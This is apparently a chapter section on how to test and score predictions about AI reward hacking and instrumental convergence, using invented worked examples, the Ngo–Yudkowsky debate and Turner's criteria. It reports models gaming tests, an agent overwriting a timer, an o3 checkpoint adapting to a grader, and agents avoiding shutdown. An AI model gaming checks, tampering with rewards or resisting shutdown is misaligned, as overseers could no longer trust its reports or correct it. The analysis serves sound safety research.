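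## Can a limit prediction be shown wrong, and how should it be scored?

Suppose researchers trained agents on many rearrangements of the same rewards, and only half of the agents avoided shutdown, although the counting argument predicts that 90 percent would. A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that the agents needed more training. That might be true, but the defender could give the same reply after any experiment, because a limit prediction doesn't specify how much training is enough.

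A limit prediction is the claim that there is some amount of optimization, N, at or beyond which every system does X. If a run stops at n and the system doesn't do X, that shows only that N, if it exists, is larger than n. Finite runs can't strictly confirm the prediction either, because a system that does X now might stop after more training, just as a rising gold reward can later fall.

An endpoint claim can still be false, and we can sometimes prove this mathematically. For example, the claim that the cleaning robot must end up covering its camera is false if the robot can also overwrite its score, though showing this doesn't require a trained robot.

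*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, an essay from August 2026, gives a current example. It discusses training in which a reward model scores a model's answers and a monitor reads its reasoning, and it calls the behavior engineers want *metastable*. A ball resting in a dip on a hillside is metastable because it stays there until something pushes it over the rim, and then rolls into the valley below. The valley represents a way of cheating that earns more reward, and better monitors raise the rim without removing the valley. The analogy helps explain how a safeguard could work for a long time and then fail. But it fits a model that behaves well as easily as one that cheats, because good behavior can be explained by saying the model hasn't crossed the rim yet.

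### Three repairs

One way to make a limit prediction testable is to state how much training the predicted behavior should take. Suppose someone estimates that a model will stumble on a certain exploit once in 10 million episodes, and that this rate won't fall during training. The chance that the model never finds the exploit in 100 million episodes is then about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so that result would be strong evidence against the estimate. Such estimates are hard to make because practice changes the rate, as it can for a robot that learns to clean before it ever touches its lens. But without an estimate, the prediction is compatible with the model never finding the exploit in a run of any length.

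A forecaster who can't predict the size of a change may still be able to predict its direction, which anyone can test at several checkpoints or network sizes. The forecaster has to specify the kind of optimization, because in the Riverraid experiments apparently the same flawed proxy did no harm when the networks grew but eventually did harm when training went on longer. How strongly a correct prediction supports the forecaster's account also depends on the rival account. If a rise and a fall are equally likely under the rival account, a correct prediction at most doubles the odds in the forecaster's favor. If the rival account implies that better agents will also do better by the true measure, correctly predicting a fall is stronger evidence.

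The third repair is to make a prediction that contradicts a rival account. This is usually the most informative of the three, and an example with invented numbers shows how much difference it can make.

### Twenty environments and two accounts

Researchers train agents in 20 environments, each with one exploit that raises the score. In ten of them the exploit is easy to reach, meaning that untrained agents use it by accident at least once in 1,000 episodes. In the other ten, untrained agents never use it in a million episodes. After training, agents use the exploit in eight of the ten environments where it is easy to reach and in one of the other ten.

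Account A is based on reasoning about optimal policies. It gives every exploit a 90 percent chance of use, because using it always scores higher. Account B also includes exploration, and gives a 90 percent chance to exploits within reach of exploration and 5 percent to the others. The table shows the probability each account gave to the results.

| Environments | Used | Unused | Probability under A | Probability under B | B's advantage |
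|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 8 | 2 | 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0043 | 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0043 | None |
| Out of reach | 1 | 9 | 0.9 × 0.1⁹ = 0.0000000009 | 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.032 | 35 million to 1 |

The eight exploits out of ten in the easy environments are a success for account A, but account B made the same forecast, so they leave the odds between the two unchanged. In the hard environments, each of the nine unused exploits multiplies the odds in favor of B by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, and the one that an agent did use divides them by 0.9/0.05, or 18. Together, these results multiply the odds in favor of B by 9.5⁹/18, or about 35 million.

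This figure is hard to take literally because it assumes the 20 results are independent. If a single quirk of the training algorithm explains all nine unused exploits, they are closer to one case than to nine, and one case multiplies the odds by only 9.5. The figure also depends on how extreme account A is. A milder version that gave the hard exploits a 50 percent chance would lose by a factor of only 32.

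The researchers also have to sort the environments before training. If they call an exploit "out of reach" because no agent found it, no result can show account B wrong.

### Why a catalogue has no success rate

Nearly all the evidence in this example comes from the nine unused exploits, which a catalogue would leave out. Suppose a catalogue lists 30 exploits. If the environments its contributors worked with had 40 exploitable flaws, agents exploited 75 percent of them. If there were 4,000 flaws, agents exploited 0.75 percent. The catalogue would look the same in both cases. Because it lists only exploits that agents used, it can't help decide between accounts A and B.

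The bias could also make gaming look less common than it is, because some agents exploit flaws without anyone noticing and companies may keep embarrassing cases to themselves. A catalogue refutes the claim that agents never game their scores, and engineers can use it to learn what to look for. But calculating a rate requires counting the opportunities first, as Roth and colleagues did with their planted answers. Auditors could do the same for unplanted flaws by listing a benchmark's flaws before anyone trains on it.

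Forecasts have a similar selection problem. People probably quote an old warning more often if it came true, so a fair score has to start from everything the forecaster predicted.

### "The argument is about stronger systems"

Defenders of endpoint claims often reply to negative results that their argument is about much more capable systems than today's. This reply is fair if the argument had that limit from the start, as Cohen's did. But if an agent's failure to tamper with its reward is not evidence about a future system because the agent is too weak, then another weak agent's success at tampering is not evidence about that system either. Someone who uses this reply can't also cite the boat that circled in a lagoon as strong evidence about superintelligence.

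A more careful version of the reply allows hits to count for more than misses. Suppose a theory about advanced AI gives a 10 percent chance that a present-day agent tampers in a certain test, while a rival theory gives 1 percent. Tampering multiplies the odds in favor of the theory over its rival by 10, while not tampering multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so the theory's defender can reasonably give little weight to one miss. But a hundred independent misses multiply the odds by (0.90/0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 14,000. The defender can give hits more weight than misses only if her theory implied beforehand that hits would be rare, and she still has to count the misses.

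The reply also needs a limit, because developers can nearly always build a stronger system than the latest one. A defender should say which abilities would make a system relevant to the argument.

### Does a deep theory need advance predictions?

In 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a written conversation. Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects sufficiently capable systems to behave roughly as *expected utility theory* describes. They would multiply the value they place on each possible outcome by its probability and choose the plan with the highest total. Ngo, who later made the 2022 forecast about goals tied to supervision, asked him which successful predictions people had made with this theory.

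Ngo's best argument is that people who see an elegant theory fit the facts they already know tend to overestimate how much those facts support it. Even very clever people have made this mistake, and predicting new facts is nearly the only reliable protection. Ngo also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places, as evolution and probability theory have been. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check yet implied so little about things people can check.

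Yudkowsky replied that the theory makes plenty of predictions, which people dismiss because they are obvious. It predicts, for example, that someone whom a regulation stops from making money in one way will look for a way around it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex. Everyone knew that already, but organisms could in principle have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. He also argued that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both produced. In his view, someone who refuses to reason from them is still relying on unstated theories.

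Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than a law of physics would give. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and follows the guess, with less confidence than if he had a map. He also suggested that Ngo applied his standard selectively. Ngo had brought up an essay on how quickly AI will advance, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from the theories in it.

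Yudkowsky is right that the date of an observation doesn't matter in itself. The calculation for the 20 environments would be the same if the results had been recorded ten years earlier. But the theory has to actually imply the observation, and someone who already knows the result can steer the derivation toward it without noticing. Making the forecast before the result is known rules that out.

His examples also do little to favor expected utility theory over its rivals, even if they are true. A theory that people follow habits and rules of thumb implies, too, that they want some things more than others and look for new ways to earn money. Ngo's request is reasonable for an outsider who can't inspect Yudkowsky's intuitions, and the complaint about selective standards is a good reason to make the same request of everyone.

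In the discussion afterward, a defender of the theory offered a prediction that has the right form, although it concerns bacteria, which are very different from AI systems. He predicted that biologists could assign a value to each chemical in a bacterium's metabolism such that the bacterium suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. If biologists found an exception, he expected them to discover that the reaction does something useful they had overlooked. If they looked and found no such use, he said, this would count heavily against the theory.

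### Right about the wrong subject

Yudkowsky had earlier written a great deal about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. AI then advanced quickly without it, as companies trained large networks with enormous amounts of computing power. In the conversation with Ngo, he maintained that his argument was still correct about how far an AI could go once it was capable enough. He thought his mistake was overlooking a more boring route that came first.

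Ngo answered that the argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it much less relevant, and that this premise turned a correct argument into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky agreed that people should learn to state such premises out loud. Limit predictions often rely on the same premise. For example, the argument that a robot will eventually cover its lens can be right about the limit but useless as a forecast if engineers stop training long before then.

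Yudkowsky gives weight to advance predictions. In another conversation with Ngo from the series, he counted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it.

He also made claims of his own that could be shown wrong. He doubted that anyone could get an AI to produce two strawberries identical at the cellular level without the world ending. The claim specifies a level of ability, and two such strawberries in an intact world would refute it. If the claim were right, though, nobody would be left to score it. He also wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product. In a later comment, he suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". The revised sentence doesn't predict that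 this will happen, so a thriving market in self-driving cars would refute only the original.

### Turner's criteria

Turner has put his prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer in a form that others can check. Under the criteria in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, his December 2025 reassessment, it fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets three conditions:

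1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
2. This behavior came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from an instruction to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

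A further question is whether the result comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the text about AI that the model was trained on. It resolves yes if the main question does and at least one of these conditions holds: the result also appears in a model trained on no text about AI, it persists after researchers remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

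These criteria are much better than a general statement that models don't want reward, because someone who disagrees with Turner can apply them, but they still leave some decisions to the scorer. A system that chose reward in 91, 91 and 40 percent of cases in three kinds of task would average 74 percent, and the criteria don't specify whether that counts as "reliably". They also have no closing date. Without one the answer could never become a final no, so the scorer has to take a date from the question itself or add one.

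### Applying the criteria to o3

The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested seems the strongest candidate so far, and it meets the criteria only in part.

The half of the promise test in which the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty bears on the choice between reward and task. The model broke its promise in only 9 percent of those runs. In the other 91 percent, well above 70 percent, it gave up the tool it needed for its assignment. But this is one kind of task, and keeping a promise to a supervisor could reasonably count as part of the job. The odd-number hints are a second kind, but the model's response to them varied with the prompt.

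The training condition is largely met. The checkpoint came from a reinforcement learning run, and the documents that changed its beliefs never showed an AI acting on a grader's preferences. A skeptic could object that a run without safety training isn't standard, since companies normally add it before release.

These tests don't meet the condition about influencing the signal. The model adapted to its estimate of what the grader would score highly, but it didn't alter or deceive the grader. On this evidence, the main question shouldn't resolve yes, and the further question can't either.

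### Can critics shield a claim too?

A critic of limit predictions can also protect a claim by narrowing it. For its readers, Turner's 2022 essay has narrowed twice, first with a 2023 note limiting it to model-free methods and then with a 2025 explanation that it was never about specification gaming.

Turner's explanation about specification gaming mostly matches the original essay. In 2022, long before language models became known for gaming tests, *Reward is not the optimization target* defined a reward optimizer as a system that would choose reward without the task. Turner also recalls that John Wentworth, a critic, later objected that one of his training proposals didn't rule out specification gaming. Turner often cites the essay, but he didn't cite it in reply because he didn't think it applied. Still, he admits that he drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions were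 wrong before he decided that they concerned something else. The claim wasn't precise enough to score, since even its author could misread it.

The boundary between tampering and gaming is still hard to draw in some cases. One commenter on Turner's reassessment described a model that was supposed to speed up a program and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter thought this looked more like tampering than gaming. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function, but agreed that there are probably borderline cases. Turner's published criteria cover this case because they include deceiving the process that assigns reward, which a false time does. Since the criteria are published, he can't easily exclude such a case later.

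Narrowing a claim also reduces the support it gains when no counterexample appears. Suppose Turner gave a 2 percent chance that a result meeting all his conditions would appear by some date, and a rival gave 10 percent. If none appeared, the odds would shift in Turner's favor by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. If one appeared, they would shift against him by a factor of five.

A narrow prediction can also be correct without being reassuring. According to one commenter, models like o3 try to "solve the task", in a sense that includes tampering with test code, but wouldn't take control of their own reward even if they could. If so, Turner's prediction would hold, but such models might still become dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward optimizer.

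### A procedure for scoring

Whoever scores a prediction, by a defender or a critic, can work through these steps:

1. **Date.** Record when the forecaster made the prediction and which results people already knew. The CoinRun agents can't confirm an essay written a year later.
2. **Derivation.** Write down the steps that lead from the training objective to the prediction. If a precedent or a measured curve did most of the work, a hit is little evidence for reasoning from optimal policies.
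3. **Strength.** Decide whether the claim is about an endpoint, a direction or a specific system, and give credit only for the version the forecaster stated.
4. **Rival.** Find the best competing account and ask what it predicted for the same test. If it predicted the same result, the test can't decide between the two.
5. **Failures.** List every case in which the predicted behavior could have occurred, including those in which it didn't.
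6. **Score.** Compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes, using a rule that rewards honesty.

*AI forecasting two years in* is a good example of the first two steps and the last. In July 2022, its author published probability distributions for the best accuracy any AI system would reach on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks by June 30, 2023. The author also recorded the reasoning in advance and later judged it separately from the forecasts, so that bad reasoning could be identified even if a forecast was accurate by luck.

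For yes-or-no outcomes, a suitable rule is the *Brier score*, the average of (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster who states q can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated probability q equals the forecaster's actual belief p, so exaggerating makes it worse. A forecaster who believes that an exploit has a 70 percent chance of use expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*.

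Lower scores are better. Both accounts score 0.17 on the exploits within reach. On the others, account A scores 0.73 and account B scores 0.09. Over all 20 environments, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.13. Forecasting 50 percent every time, which takes no knowledge of the environments, would have scored 0.25. Account A did worse than that even though eight of its ten forecasts about exploits within reach came true.

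Most of the predictions about trained systems came without probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. If a scorer adds the probabilities afterward, the score partly measures her own judgment. For these older claims, it is better to just count hits and misses, separately for endpoint, directional and specific claims.
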